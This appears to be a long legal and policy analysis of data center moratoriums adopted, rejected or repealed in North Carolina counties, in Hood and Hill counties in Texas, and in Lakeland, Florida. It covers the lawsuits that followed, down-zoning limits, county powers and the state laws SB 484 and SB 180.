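Officials in Sanford and Lee County warned of a "legal quagmire" in a public notice and updated their rules instead of adopting a moratorium. They may have had the lawsuit against neighboring Chatham County in mind. Eco TIP has its registered office in Sanford, and the city approved a sewer extension to the company's site.

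Writing rules directly gives developers an answer sooner and avoids an argument over whether twelve months is too long. If Sanford's old rules did not allow data centers at all, officials could allow them and set standards at the same time without taking anything away from anyone. But if the old rules already allowed data centers, tightening those rules could also lead to a lawsuit, because the state limits down-zoning.

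### Moratoriums that nobody challenged

By early November, 57 North Carolina municipalities had adopted data center moratoriums, and at least 12 counties had done so by early July, according to Laissle (2026). Eco TIP's suit seems to be the only one a developer has brought against any of them. McDowell County, for example, unanimously adopted a six-month pause, the same length Stokes County rejected, and McDowell News' *Commissioners OK 6-month data center moratorium* does not mention any threat to sue.

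The rate of one lawsuit in about 60 or 70 moratoriums understates the risk for a county with a project well under way, because many of these places had no developer to object. In Apex, a developer had already withdrawn its proposal after public opposition (NCLCV, *Have Data Centers Hit a Tipping Point in NC?*). Chatham had a company with a written zoning decision and $11.3 million in invoices, and the county was sued about ten weeks after it adopted the pause. A commissioner should ask planning staff whether anyone in the county is in that position, which they can usually find out in a day or two.

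Commissioners in Surry County, which borders Stokes, accepted legal risk to get a longer pause. WFAE's *Surry County enacts two-year data center development moratorium* (2026) reported that they adopted a 60-day pause in June and unanimously extended it to two years in July. Officials said they wanted more time to research the effects of data centers as proposals appeared around the state. An extension has to rest on new facts, so this is a weak justification if the county already knew about those proposals in June.

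The county attorney, Howard Jones, tried to make the extension easier to defend in court. He said that it required a steering committee to do the research, and suggested that its members visit a data center and talk to power providers. That gives the county a research plan to show a judge. But two years is a long time for that work, and a developer with a suitable site might well win a lawsuit, though none seems to have filed one.

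Chowan County, in northeastern North Carolina, adopted its one-year moratorium by a 3-2 vote on November 23, well after the Chatham ruling. Commissioners disagreed about its length and whether it would expose the county to a lawsuit. But the ordinance has the parts a court would look for. It lists the approvals it covers, exempts projects that hold valid approvals under state law, and sets a schedule that begins with four months of study and ends with a vote on permanent rules in the last two months.

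The county's planner, Robert Daniel, pointed out that not pausing also had legal risks. Chowan's zoning ordinance doesn't mention data centers, so if somebody applied to build one, staff would have to put it in an existing category or decide that it fit none. "Either way, it's risky for the county," he said, because the applicant or the neighbors could challenge the decision. WFAE (2026) reported that Orange County's attorney, John Roberts, had described the same gap in his county's rules in April. A lawsuit in Chowan looked fairly unlikely. One resident, who works in information technology, told the commissioners that a developer would need about 100 miles of new transmission line.

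Stokes County declined to pause and was sued twice over approving Project Delta, once in March and again by November. A moratorium could not have prevented the first lawsuit, which was filed before the board could vote on one, but it would have postponed the September approval that led to the second. The residents may lose that case, but the county still has to defend it, and a successful challenger, whether a developer or a neighbor, can seek legal fees from a county. Commissioners had little reason to think that refusing the pause would keep the county out of court.

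### Allowing data centers first and restricting them later

The fourth premise, that changing the rules is safer than pausing, has become much harder to defend since late 2024. Before then, a North Carolina county could on its own initiative "down-zone" land, which broadly means reducing what the owner may do with it. The legislature removed that power in a hurricane relief bill, so a county now needs the written consent of every owner whose land it down-zones.

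The law, as Eco TIP quoted it in April 2026, covers three kinds of change: lowering the allowed density, reducing the number of permitted uses, and creating a "nonconformity" on nonresidential land. A nonconformity is a building, lot or use that met the old rules but breaks the new ones. In September, Forsyth's staff still described the law as a limit on tightening the county's rules.

Suppose a county allows data centers in its industrial districts in July, then finds in December that they are too loud and wants to stop allowing them. It would need a signature from every affected landowner, including anyone hoping to sell to a data center company. If the county had paused first and never allowed data centers, it would need no signatures, because the owners would not have lost anything.

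The Stokes County commissioners acted in the riskier order. Before July 13, the zoning ordinance did not validly allow data centers anywhere because the January amendment was void. The new text amendments allowed them in the heavy manufacturing conditional district. The county may have given owners of land already in that district a use that it can't take back without their consent. Inside Climate News had counted about a dozen such properties when it examined the January version. Conditions from earlier rezonings may still bar data centers on some of them.

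Most of the county is in a better position because a farm outside the district still needs a rezoning, which the commissioners can refuse. Future boards can also write some new standards for vacant land in the district. A larger setback doesn't make a building nonconforming if nobody has built it yet, though a very large one could reduce the density enough to count as down-zoning. A general noise ordinance might avoid the problem because it wouldn't be a zoning rule, but it would also have to work for sawmills and concerts.

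The September rezoning probably settled the matter for Project Delta. A later board could not simply change the land back to residential-agricultural over the owner's objection, even if voters had elected every member to do so. This is a strong reason for a county to finish its standards for data centers before allowing them, and a moratorium is one way to get the time.

The down-zoning law forbids a county to "initiate" a down-zoning without consent, and Eco TIP argues that Chatham did so when it paused data centers to write stricter rules. If the courts accept this, a county that already allows data centers by right could rarely pause them to reconsider. Eco TIP's reading of "initiate" seems quite broad, because a county that studies a use may end up leaving it alone or adding only rules that the law permits. But the argument is stronger in Chatham than it would be elsewhere, because the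 county's manager had told the commissioners that the new standards would no longer allow data centers by right.

This argument would have had little force in Stokes County before the July amendments, because there was no permitted use to take away. After the commissioners voted to allow data centers, a landowner in the heavy manufacturing district could at least have made the argument, so the county's safest time to pause was just before that vote.

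The legislature could change any of this. A bill to regulate data center development across the state was pending in the Senate in early July, according to Laissle. There is no sign it had become law by the end of October, when local leaders and environmental activists in Chatham County called for a statewide moratorium. Taylor reported in *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) that organizers counted Chatham as the sixth county to make that demand. A statewide pause would spare small counties from each defending its own ordinance, though developers with vested rights could still sue.

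## The argument that a county has no power to pause: Hood and Hill counties, Texas

Eco TIP's lawsuit mostly challenges how Chatham County used a power that North Carolina counties have. A county that adopts a moratorium without a required notice or explanation can usually redo it properly. In Texas, opponents argue that counties have no power to adopt a moratorium at all, a problem that only the legislature can fix.

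Two rural counties near Fort Worth faced this objection in 2026. Hood County's commissioners rejected a six-month pause twice in February. Hill County's commissioners adopted a one-year pause on May 12 and repealed it on June 4, eight days after a developer sued. During the May meeting, one commissioner asked the county attorney, David Holmes, whether changes to the draft could make it legal. "You can revise it however you want," Holmes replied, but he did not believe they had the authority, according to RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026).

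The argument against a pause in Texas runs roughly as follows:

1. A Texas county has only the powers that the state gives it.
2. The state has not given counties the power to pause development.
3. A pause without that power is void, however good the commissioners' reasons.
4. A developer or the state would sue, and taxpayers would bear the cost.
5. Therefore, commissioners should vote against a pause even if they want one.

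### What Texas counties may do

Hardly anyone disputed the first premise. A Texas county's governing board is called a commissioners court, although it is not a court of law. It consists of four commissioners and a county judge, who leads the board and votes with them. The board can use only the powers that state law grants or necessarily implies, and for most counties those do not include zoning. Robert Paterson, a land-use professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the state has always treated counties as "rural toddlers".

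Texas cities, unlike counties, have zoning power. San Marcos used it to ban data centers, and land experts thought other cities could also have more success than counties, according to *San Marcos ban data centers, testing its local control* (Ma, 2026). Developers have good reason to build outside city limits. The Tribune found that only 12 percent of existing Texas data centers are in unincorporated areas, but nearly half of the planned ones would be.

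The second premise is harder to prove because it requires searching everything the legislature has passed. State lawyers did part of that search for the Texas Attorney General's *Opinion No. AC-0003* (2023), after Franklin County asked whether it could pause large solar projects. They found no statute that specifically authorized such a moratorium. The county had cited its powers over roads, but those cover traffic, weight limits and repairs, not the construction of solar projects.

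### The reply that counties must protect health and water

Supporters of a pause replied that a county has to protect its residents. In Hood County, one commissioner argued that this duty included protecting them from unchecked data center expansion, The Texas Tribune reported. Residents worried most about water, and they had trouble getting a clear estimate of how much the projects would use. The developer of Comanche Circle, a proposed campus of about 2,600 acres, told the local water district that it would use 150,000 gallons a day once built. He later said the figure was wrong and that his three Hood County projects together would use less than 50,000. Six of the seven proposals that developers submitted to the county gave no estimate of power use.

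This is a strong argument for studying data centers before approving them, but it doesn't show that a county may stop taking applications while it does so. A Franklin County commissioner had tried to base that power on a state law that lets counties "enforce any law that is reasonably necessary to protect the public health". The state's lawyers answered that enforcing a law means making people obey one that already exists. On that reading, a county could act against a data center that broke a health law but could not use this statute to create a new restriction.

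That is probably the right reading of "enforce", and it leaves Hill County with little to rely on. But the lawyers considered only the statutes that Franklin County and its supporters had cited, and they were predicting how a court would rule. Hood County also had a statute of its own.

### Hood County's special law

In 1999 the legislature gave Hood County extra power over development through Subchapter K of the Local Government Code. Its stated reason was that the whole county drains into Lake Granbury and the Brazos River, which attract visitors from across Texas (*Tex. Local Gov't Code Section 231.221*). The commissioners may regulate how much of a lot an owner builds on, the size of buildings, and water and wastewater facilities, among other things. Under this law, they were already reviewing data center developers' concept plans, which are early outlines of their projects.

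The moratorium they considered on February 10 relied on the same law. The draft order, Hood County Commissioners Court's *Approving Amendments to the Hood County Development Permit Regulations* (2026), would have paused applications for large industrial projects, including data centers, factories, and power plants. During the six-month pause, consultants and a citizen advisory commission would have drafted new rules. Complete applications already filed with the county would have been exempt. Other developers could have asked for a waiver if the delay would take away a vested right or all economically viable use of their land.

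The order would have met much of what North Carolina requires of a moratorium, but good drafting could help Hood County only if Subchapter K allowed a moratorium.

There is a reasonable case that the power to write rules for a watershed includes the power to pause applications, because the rules are much less useful if developers can file their plans while the county is still writing them. But the order listed seven subjects for the new rules, from lot coverage to parks, and none of them gives the county power to stop accepting applications. The legislature has also written separate provisions on moratoriums for cities, which suggests that it doesn't treat a pause as an automatic part of regulating development. Pennsylvania's supreme court took a similar view of zoning in 2001.

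State Representative David Cook told the commissioners that they did have the power and that an earlier commissioners court had adopted a four-month moratorium, Texas Scorecard reported. The precedent is weak evidence, since a county can exceed its powers for four months without being sued. Hood County's claim to the power seems arguable, but the county might not have won in court.

### The letter and the two votes

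Eight hours into the February 10 meeting, the county attorney revealed a letter from State Senator Paul Bettencourt, a Houston Republican who chaired the Senate's local government committee. Bettencourt had written it that day to Attorney General Ken Paxton, with the subject line "Proposed Illegal County Moratorium on Development", according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. He encouraged Paxton to investigate any county that adopted a moratorium and to consider legal action.

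Bettencourt and State Representative Jared Patterson based much of their case on House Bill 2559, a 2025 law that regulates how cities impose moratoriums. They reasoned that the legislature would have included counties in the law if counties had the same power, according to Texas Scorecard's *Hood County Rejects Citizen Pleas for Moratorium on Data Centers*. This is a fair inference about counties in general, but a law about cities does not repeal a special grant to Hood County. Shelby Slawson, who represented the county in the Texas House, replied that their general rule was "technically correct" but that they had overlooked the 1999 law, according to Texas Scorecard's *Lawmakers Respond to Hood County Data Center Controversy*.

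The commissioners then voted three to two against the pause. Kevin Andrews, Jack Wilson and County Judge Ron Massingill opposed it, and Dave Eagle and Nannette Samuelson supported it. Eagle called the document "a threat letter", and the Tribune reported that support for the pause collapsed as soon as the commissioners heard its contents.

The letter may not have changed the result, however. Andrews and Massingill argued at the meeting that counties had little authority over development and could not afford the lawsuits. If they had already made up their minds, the letter mattered only if it persuaded Wilson, who did not respond to the Tribune's interview requests.

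On February 24, the same three members rejected the pause again. By then they could cite opinions from the county attorney, the Texas Association of Counties and an outside law firm. KERA News' *Hood County rejects second data center moratorium* (2026) reported that Andrews told residents the "short answer" was that the county was not authorized to impose a moratorium. In its press release *Facing the Threat of Being Sued by the State*, Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wanted the pause, attributed the defeat to fear of a legal battle with the state.

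Andrews gave the Tribune both reasons, saying that he had to follow the law and "not get the county sued". A commissioner who believes a pause is illegal should vote against it even if nobody would sue, but one who thinks it is probably legal and votes no for fear of legal costs is letting the side with more money settle the question. Eagle wanted a judge to decide, telling Massingill, "This needs to get down to the courthouse."

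### The request to the attorney general

The majority preferred to ask Paxton, and County Attorney Matthew Mills wrote to him on February 23 to ask whether Subchapter K allowed a moratorium and, if so, for how long. Delta County, which has no such special law, asked more broadly whether Texas counties have any express power to adopt a moratorium.

An attorney general's opinion costs a county much less than a lawsuit, but it can take a long time. If the commissioners had adopted the six-month pause on February 10, it would have ended by August 10. Hood County was still waiting for an answer on August 11, according to *Data center industry contributes thousands to Paxton campaign* (Love, 2026), and no opinion seems to have followed. The donations Love reported are poor evidence of why Paxton had not answered, because they went to his campaign for the U.S. Senate, where thousands of dollars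 is not a large sum.

### What Hood County did instead

On February 24, the commissioners also voted unanimously to ask Governor Greg Abbott for a special legislative session on data centers. Among other things, they wanted the state to give counties a meaningful role in decisions about land and resources. The legislature's next regular session would not begin until 2027.

In March they took stronger measures under existing law. They unanimously required developers to disclose far more about water, energy and drainage, and cut the share of a property that buildings, parking lots and other structures could cover from 50 percent to 10 percent. On an 862-acre site, the size of the proposed Fort Spunky data center campus, the maximum coverage would fall from 431 acres to 86.

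A permanent limit like this could do more to keep data centers out than a six-month pause. It also has a firmer legal basis, because the Texas Local Government Code's *Development Regulations Generally* lists lot coverage first among the things Hood County may regulate. But the county could still have misused that power. Matt Long, who helped write the rules, admitted that he wanted strict rules for data centers "so none of them come". A developer's lawyer could cite that remark to argue that the 10 percent limit has little to do with protecting a lake.

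The commissioners had rejected the pause partly to avoid being sued, but developers sued them anyway. After the local water utility refused to serve Fort Spunky, the commissioners voted three to two to revoke their approval of its concept plan. The developer, Pacifico Energy, sued about three weeks later for at least $250,000. The commissioners also twice delayed a vote on two other projects, which led to a second lawsuit. The developer of Comanche Circle argued in a letter that Hood County had no power to require a concept plan at all. The argument against a moratorium could therefore also be used against the ordinary review that Andrews and Massingill had offered as the alternative.

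In July a judge dismissed a lawsuit seeking automatic approval of two data centers in Hood County (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*). The developers had argued that the law should treat their plans as approved because the county missed its deadlines. They appealed. Texas Policy Research, a group that favors limited government, describes the ruling in *The Hood County Data Center Lawsuit* as mainly about procedure and statutory interpretation. The ruling does not settle whether Hood County could have adopted a moratorium.

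Massingill did not run for reelection. Mark Lowery, a Republican running unopposed to replace him, called himself "a solid no" on data centers. In Stokes County, one new commissioner might have been enough to defeat Project Delta. Lowery could give Hood County a third vote for a pause, but he would have no more legal power than Massingill had.

### Hill County's three-week pause

Hill County had no special law to rely on, and its officials knew they were taking a risk. Its pause covered new data centers, power generation and large battery storage outside city limits. County Judge Shane Brassell knew of at least eight data center projects. Developers did not have to tell the county their plans, so he had heard about most of the projects from farmers selling their land. The four commissioners split two to two on May 12, and Brassell broke the tie in favor of the pause.

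RCM Hill, the developer that later sued, quotes Brassell as saying "it's illegal" and Commissioner Jim Holcomb as saying "it's against the law" shortly before both voted yes. An opponent chose these short quotations, and they may leave out a lot of context. But Brassell and at least two commissioners told The Texas Tribune that they expected lawsuits. Holcomb hoped state leaders would see the vote as "a plea for help" rather than defiance.

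Paterson told the Tribune that Texas had no good test case on county moratoriums, but that Hill County was on "good grounds" because its pause had an end date and officials wanted to study risks to health and safety. The end date and the officials' purpose are good reasons to think the county would have used a power to pause reasonably, but they do not show that it had that power.

RCM Hill filed its lawsuit in federal court on May 27. It wanted to build Project Aquila, a 1,235-megawatt data center, and said it had spent nearly $1 million and more than 16 months preparing. It had contracts to buy over 800 acres for about $100,000 an acre, although the county appraised most of the land at $7,100 an acre. Brassell had earlier signed a letter confirming that Hill County had no zoning plan and required no building permits.

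RCM Hill also had a deadline. The state's main grid operator, ERCOT, was choosing projects for a one-time planning study called Batch Zero, and by July 10 the company had to attest that it held every discretionary local approval it needed, or that it needed none. It could not attest to either during the moratorium, and it said missing the study would delay the project by a year or more. Nobody seems to have identified a similar deadline for Project Delta.

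RCM Hill argued that the county had acted without legal power, taken its property without compensation and denied it due process. It sought $100 million in damages, Goldenstein reported. That figure looks high, because the company had not yet bought the land and the county repealed the moratorium more than a month before the July deadline. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 2002 that even a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking of property. Still, a small county could reasonably decide not to risk a ruling against it.

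The commissioners unanimously repealed the pause after about three weeks. County leaders said they wanted to protect taxpayers, according to Texas Public Radio's *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026). The commissioners replaced the pause with a checklist of questions for developers of major industrial projects about water use, traffic, noise and economic effects. The checklist also requires notice to nearby residents and local media. It may not let the commissioners refuse a project if they dislike the developer's answers.

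Brassell still called the moratorium a success, saying that some of the less desirable projects had left the county and that officials had gained time to write the checklist. The departures are hard to verify because Hill County never had a full list of projects. Brassell thought the checklist was easier to defend legally because it drew on several state statutes, but K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) notes that its legality is also in question. K&L Gates, which advises companies on such projects, thought the quick repeal appeared to support RCM Hill's view of county power. The repeal is weak evidence for that view, because a county that expected to win might also have backed down with $100 million at stake. The lawsuit remained active after the repeal.

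The argument that a county has no power to impose a pause succeeded in both counties without a court ruling on it. The risk of a lawsuit helped stop Hood County from adopting a pause, and Hill County gave up its pause because it was sued. The argument is probably correct about Hill County and less certain about Hood, but that uncertainty did not help Hood's residents, because the county would have had to pay for the lawsuit that settled the question.

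### Why the argument is weaker in North Carolina and Florida

North Carolina gives counties zoning power and expressly allows them to adopt moratoriums, so a developer challenging one usually has to show that the county broke the rules for moratoriums. Towns without their own zoning, such as Rural Hall, may be an exception. Florida cities also have zoning power and broad authority to pass local laws unless the state forbids it. Unlike Hill County, Lakeland therefore doesn't need a state law authorizing its pause, and opponents would have to find one that takes the power away.

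## How Lakeland's pause was drafted, delayed and adopted

Lakeland's commissioners adopted their moratorium about nine weeks after the first big protest over Project Swan. They would have voted two weeks sooner if a newspaper had printed a legal notice on time. All seven commissioners eventually said they wanted some kind of pause, so the harder question is whether Florida law allowed one.

### Project Swan and the crowded meeting

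Ryan Companies wanted to build its 600,000-square-foot data center on 60.5 acres of undeveloped land near Old Tampa Highway and Wilkinson Road. Some of the land was outside the city limits, and the company had asked Lakeland to annex it. The company had not yet applied for zoning, and its plan was in concept review, an early stage in which city staff tell a developer what a formal application must address.

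In early June, more than 50 residents went to a City Commission meeting to oppose the plan. The next day, the developer's lawyer canceled a review meeting with city staff, and the city's online system listed the plan as "withdrawn", according to WUSF's *Facing intense opposition, developer voluntarily ends Lakeland data center quest* (2026).

Residents' opposition may not have been the only reason the developer withdrew. That same day, it received 13 pages of discouraging comments from 15 city departments and specialties. To proceed, the company might have needed the city to redesignate residential and business park land as industrial, create new zoning for some parcels and rewrite existing approvals on others. Each step would have required public hearings and votes. Part of the site still had industrial approvals from a fertilizer plant proposal more than a decade old, but planner Audrey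 McGuire warned the developer not to treat them as permission for heavier industry.

The project was also more active than the word "withdrawn" suggested. Larry Little, the city's communications director, said the developer could take six months or three years to answer the comments. On June 11, WUSF's *Lakeland commissioners to consider 12-month pause on data centers* (2026) described the project as still active, and in July the developer came back to argue for it. The commissioners had no zoning application to decide, but the developer plainly still wanted to build.

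### The June draft

Commissioners Stephanie Madden and Guy LaLonde raised the idea of a pause. Both had watched Governor Ron DeSantis sign SB 484, the state's new data center law, in Lakeland on May 7. Madden compared data centers to million-square-foot warehouses, 5G equipment and tiny homes, which had all arrived faster than the city could write rules for them. LaLonde wanted independent studies and thought a year was a reasonable amount of time for them.

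On June 12, the commissioners told City Attorney Palmer Davis to draft a twelve-month moratorium. LkldNow (2026) reported that four of the seven commissioners were present and all four agreed. Davis suggested limiting the pause to customers that would draw at least 50 megawatts, the threshold in SB 484, because City Hall probably had a "data center" for its own computers.

By July the draft instead protected City Hall by exempting equipment that an organization uses for its own work. It now covered data centers of any size that serve outside customers. Madden had helped start the process, but she and two colleagues wanted a narrower pause and voted against the final version.

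The original timetable called for a first hearing on July 6 and a second, with a vote, on July 20. On June 26 the city posted an estimate of the moratorium's effect on businesses. State law probably did not require one for this ordinance, but the city prepared it anyway so that "no inadvertent procedural issue" could get in the way, according to the City of Lakeland's *Moratorium Business Impact Estimate*. The city later ran into an unintended procedural problem.

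### Why July 6 did not count

Florida requires a city to advertise a public hearing on such an ordinance in a local newspaper at least ten days ahead. Davis told the commissioners that his office and the city clerk's had sent the notice to *The Ledger*, but that the paper's parent company did not publish it in time, LkldNow reported.

The City of Lakeland (2026) had also announced the July 6 hearing on its website, but that did not replace the newspaper notice. The *Notice of Proposed Moratorium on Data Centers and Large Load Customers* (2026), which the city posted for the final hearing, labels the website a "secondary notice." Davis moved the two official hearings to July 20 and August 3, but recommended that the commissioners still listen to the people who had already come to speak.

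Lakeland caught its mistake before any vote, so the error only delayed the moratorium by two weeks. The city handled this much better than Stokes County, which admitted its own notice failure only after residents sued. If Lakeland's commissioners had counted July 6 as an official hearing, any developer would have had an easy argument for throwing out the moratorium.

The two-week delay probably did the city no other harm, because the draft covered pending applications that had not received final approval, including any filed during those two weeks.

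### What people said on July 6

The meeting lasted more than four hours. Tyler Lohmiller of Ryan Companies told the commissioners that Project Swan was "not an AI data center" but a "cloud data storage edge facility". He said it would have about 500,000 square feet and draw roughly 100 megawatts when fully built. He added that the company was not looking for handouts.

An edge facility stores or processes data close to the people who use it, and most are fairly small, but a 100-megawatt site would draw twice Florida's threshold for a large load customer. Lohmiller may have been right about what the servers would do, but residents were worried about noise, water, traffic and electricity. Those depend mostly on the site's size and cooling, not on whether its servers run AI or store files. A later tenant could also replace storage servers with AI equipment, as far as the site's power and cooling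 allowed.

The other 19 speakers all opposed the project. They included Sam Romain, chairman of the Polk County Republican Party, and Spike Poma of the county's Democratic Socialists of America, so opposition in Lakeland crossed party lines much as it had in Stokes. Mike Schmidt, a former county planning commissioner, made one of the more useful suggestions because it was specific. He wanted the city to use the year-long pause to hire an independent engineering firm that understood data centers.

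Several speakers said a moratorium did not go far enough and called for a full ban. City staff thought the zoning code, which doesn't mention data centers, already amounted to a ban, but an explicit one is much harder to argue around.

### The two official hearings

On July 20, Commissioner Chad McLeod asked whether the moratorium was necessary or just a reaction, according to LkldNow's *Take a breath experts weigh in on data center moratorium*. Commissioner Ashley Troutman wanted to change the wording. Davis told them that any substantial change would require a new first hearing. On the city's two-week schedule, a rewritten ordinance could not have passed before mid-August.

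That rule probably helped the broad version. A commissioner with doubts could either delay the pause again or adopt it and fix it later. McLeod pointed out that the commission could change the timeline or exempt a particular use after the moratorium passed.

Nearly all of the 19 residents who spoke that day supported the pause, though three wanted a longer one or a ban. Some residents had accused officials of corruption and secret deals. Mayor Sara Roberts McCarley denied both and said the commissioners had not signed any nondisclosure agreements about the project.

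The commissioners adopted the moratorium on August 3:

| For | Against |
|---|---|
| Sara Roberts McCarley (mayor) | Stephanie Madden |
| Terry Coney | Mike Musick |
| Guy LaLonde Jr. | Ashley Troutman |
| Chad McLeod | |

All 16 members of the public who spoke wanted a pause or stronger protections. Resident Magdalene DuPree got laughs when she told the commissioners that nobody was complaining about "you not letting in enough projects for development", LkldNow reported. The moratorium took effect immediately.

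If McLeod's doubts had led him to vote no, the ordinance would have failed four to three. But the three dissenters said they supported a pause, so a defeat would probably have led to a narrower draft rather than a refusal like the one Stokes County residents got.

### "Belt and suspenders"

Davis called the moratorium a "belt and suspenders" approach because staff thought the city's code already prohibited data centers. Chuck Barmby, the city's development review manager, explained on July 6 that staff presume the code prohibits any use it doesn't list, LkldNow reported. The code doesn't list data centers. In its business estimate, the city described the number of companies affected as "minimal".

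Tallahassee's city commissioners rejected a pause three to two because their code already barred data centers, according to WTXL's *Leon County moves to pause large scale data centers*. McLeod raised nearly the same objection in a question on July 20.

The weakness of Lakeland's presumption against data centers is that a developer can dispute it. In her review of Project Swan, McGuire wrote that the city would presume data centers prohibited unless the applicant showed that one was "essentially the same as another permitted use". A developer might compare a data center to a warehouse full of equipment, or point to the two or three small data centers already operating in the city. When Troutman asked how the city had approved those, Barmby said that their buildings might have been built for another purpose. That is plausible, but a city attorney would not want to rely on it in court.

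A presumption also doesn't stop a developer from asking the commissioners to change the rules, and Project Swan would have needed several changes. During the moratorium, staff may not accept such requests, including requests to amend the comprehensive plan, the long-range document that guides what a city allows where. The moratorium also keeps the city's utilities from serving new data centers outside the city limits, where the zoning code doesn't apply.

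In Stokes County, Sonya Cox argued that a pause was unnecessary because the commissioners would vote on every project. Lakeland's commissioners would have had several votes on Project Swan, and the city's code presumably barred it, but a majority still thought a pause was worthwhile. Their reasoning seems better, because the pause had little downside if the code already prohibited data centers and protected the city if a developer could show that it did not.

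### Home rule and the two court cases

Florida's constitution gives cities "home rule", a broad power to pass local laws, which Hill County did not have. The City of Lakeland's *Proposed Ordinance No. 26-018* (2026) relies on that power and on the state planning law that requires cities to keep a comprehensive plan and development rules. It also cites two court decisions.

In *Tahoe-Sierra*, the U.S. Supreme Court decided that the Lake Tahoe moratorium was not automatically a taking of property. The Court said that judges should look at the circumstances, including how long a moratorium lasts. It also suggested that moratoriums of more than a year may deserve special skepticism. Lakeland's moratorium lasts twelve months, just within that limit.

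The other is *WCI Communities v. City of Coral Springs*, a 2004 decision by a Florida appeals court. It allows a local government to adopt a moratorium to keep things as they are if the moratorium is rationally related to its effort to change its development rules. Lakeland can easily pass this test because its ordinance requires staff to prepare those changes.

Both decisions support the general idea of a pause, but neither could settle whether Florida's legislature has since forbidden one. The laws relevant to that question are SB 484, which the city cited, and SB 180, which it did not.

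### What SB 484 protects

SB 484 became Chapter 2026-65 of Florida's laws. It passed the House 92 to 16 and the Senate 31 to 6, according to *Local community planning has a double standard in Florida* (Busch, 2026), an opinion piece from the planning nonprofit 1000 Friends of Florida. DeSantis said in a statement published by the Florida Municipal Electric Association that the law ensured that local governments "maintain the authority to reject data center development".

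Under the Florida Legislature's *An act relating to data centers* (2026), local governments "shall maintain" the planning and land development powers "granted by law with respect to large load customers". A city can maintain only a power it already has, so this sentence probably doesn't create a new power to pause.

SB 484's sentence on local authority also covers only large load customers, meaning those expected to draw at least 50 megawatts. Lakeland's business estimate describes the law more broadly, as preserving local authority over "Data Centers and Large Load Customers". The legislature's findings cite data centers as an example of a use with heavy utility demands, but the sentence on local authority does not mention smaller data centers. Lakeland's moratorium covers them anyway. Madden, Musick and Troutman disliked that part of the ordinance, which is also the part SB 484 does least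 to protect.

SB 484 is more helpful for a project of Project Swan's size. It directs local governments to address such projects through their plans and development rules, which Lakeland said it needed time to write. It also bars regional water districts from issuing a large data center a water permit for a use that local zoning and planning rules prohibit.

### Whether SB 180 forbids the pause

SB 180 is a 2025 hurricane recovery law that also restricts local land-use rules, including many that have little to do with hurricanes. The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026), which staff wrote for a bill to amend the law, describes two restrictions.

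For one year after a hurricane makes landfall, the law bars certain counties, and the cities in them, from adopting a moratorium on construction on *any* property. It covers counties that are in a federal disaster declaration and lie at least partly within 100 miles of the storm's track. Hurricane Milton made landfall on October 9, 2024, so the restriction it triggered ended well before Lakeland began drafting. Another hurricane nearby would start a new one-year restriction.

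The law also imposes a longer freeze, from August 2024 to October 1, 2027, in every county covered by the disaster declarations for Hurricanes Debby, Helene and Milton. Busch pointed out that this includes every county in Florida. The freeze bars moratoriums only on property that those hurricanes damaged, but it also bars any "more restrictive or burdensome" change to a comprehensive plan, to development rules or to the procedure for reviewing applications. Such changes are void from the beginning.

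The freeze's ban on moratoriums does not seem to cover a data center on undeveloped land in west Lakeland. A developer would have to argue that Lakeland had adopted a more burdensome review procedure. That argument is plausible, since the city would refuse to consider an application for a year.

Lakeland has two decent replies. First, the legislature dealt with moratoriums separately and limited that ban to storm-damaged property. That limit would have been pointless if the general words about procedures banned every other moratorium too. Second, the city can say that its pause is not "more restrictive" because the code already prohibited data centers.

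That second reply works well for Project Swan, but not for everyone the ordinance covers. Before August, an existing data center might have been able to expand, and so might a factory that needed 50 megawatts and stood on land already zoned for it. Lakeland could also cite SB 484 for the factory, which would be a large load customer. For a small data center, the city would have to rely on its reading of SB 180 alone.

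Lawyers also disagree about how the two laws fit together. Courts often prefer a later, more specific law to an earlier, more general one, which favors SB 484. But SB 484 preserves only powers "granted by law," and a developer could argue that SB 180 had already removed some of those powers. After DeSantis signed SB 484, Pinellas County leaders were waiting for legal opinions on whether it overrode parts of SB 180, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *DeSantis signs bill regulating costs, water use tied to large-scale data centers*. In late August, the Daytona Chamber's *County Council Update* (2026) still described the legality of local data center bans as unclear.

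The Florida Senate unanimously passed SB 840, which would have ended SB 180's freeze on June 30, 2026, six days before Lakeland's July 6 meeting, but the House never gave the bill a hearing. At least 25 cities and counties have challenged SB 180 in court. A judge refused to block the law while the case continued and found that the local governments lacked standing to bring most of their claims, but allowed them to keep arguing that the law imposes costs on them without providing the money to cover those costs. The law was still in force at the end of July, according to Madrid, Sellers and colleagues (2026), in *How Florida's 2025 Emergencies Law Sped Up Hotel Approval on Miami Beach*.

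### How Lakeland and its neighbors handled the risk

Lakeland's ordinance does not mention SB 180 or include the city's best answer to it, a finding that the code already prohibited data centers. The ordinance states only that the code does not "specifically classify" them, which is weaker than the business estimate's statement that they "are not currently permitted". Including the finding would not have hurt the city. Davis may have preferred not to draw attention to the issue, but a developer's lawyer is unlikely to overlook a law so well known in the Florida development industry.

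The risk is real because SB 180 lets residents and business owners sue and recover their legal fees if they win. For some claims, if a local government doesn't fix the problem within 14 days of a warning, the challenger is entitled to an order blocking the rule while the case continues. Madrid and colleagues, lawyers at Holland & Knight, describe how a client planning a hotel in Miami Beach used SB 180 to skip a vote that the city had recently begun requiring for certain hotels.

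Ryan Companies would have gained much less from the same tactic. The hotel went on to a design board that was ready to review it. Even if Ryan Companies had overturned the moratorium, the code would presumably still have barred its project, and commissioners would have had little reason to rezone the land for a company that had just sued them.

The state government also seems unlikely to sue over a pause like Lakeland's. Busch noted that the Department of Commerce had declared some local plan changes void under SB 180. But in April, after Fort Meade, also in Polk County, approved a hyperscale data center, the department's secretary criticized the city for poor public facility planning. On data centers, at least, state officials seemed more worried about a city approving one too easily than about a city pausing them.

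County attorneys elsewhere were more cautious than Davis. In Hillsborough County, a commissioner who wanted a five-year moratorium changed course after the county attorney explained SB 180, according to Business Observer's *Hillsborough latest locality to take up ban on data centers*. Walton County's attorney also warned that the law might already limit what commissioners could do, according to Mid Bay News' *Walton Officials Push for Urgent Ban on Data Centers*.

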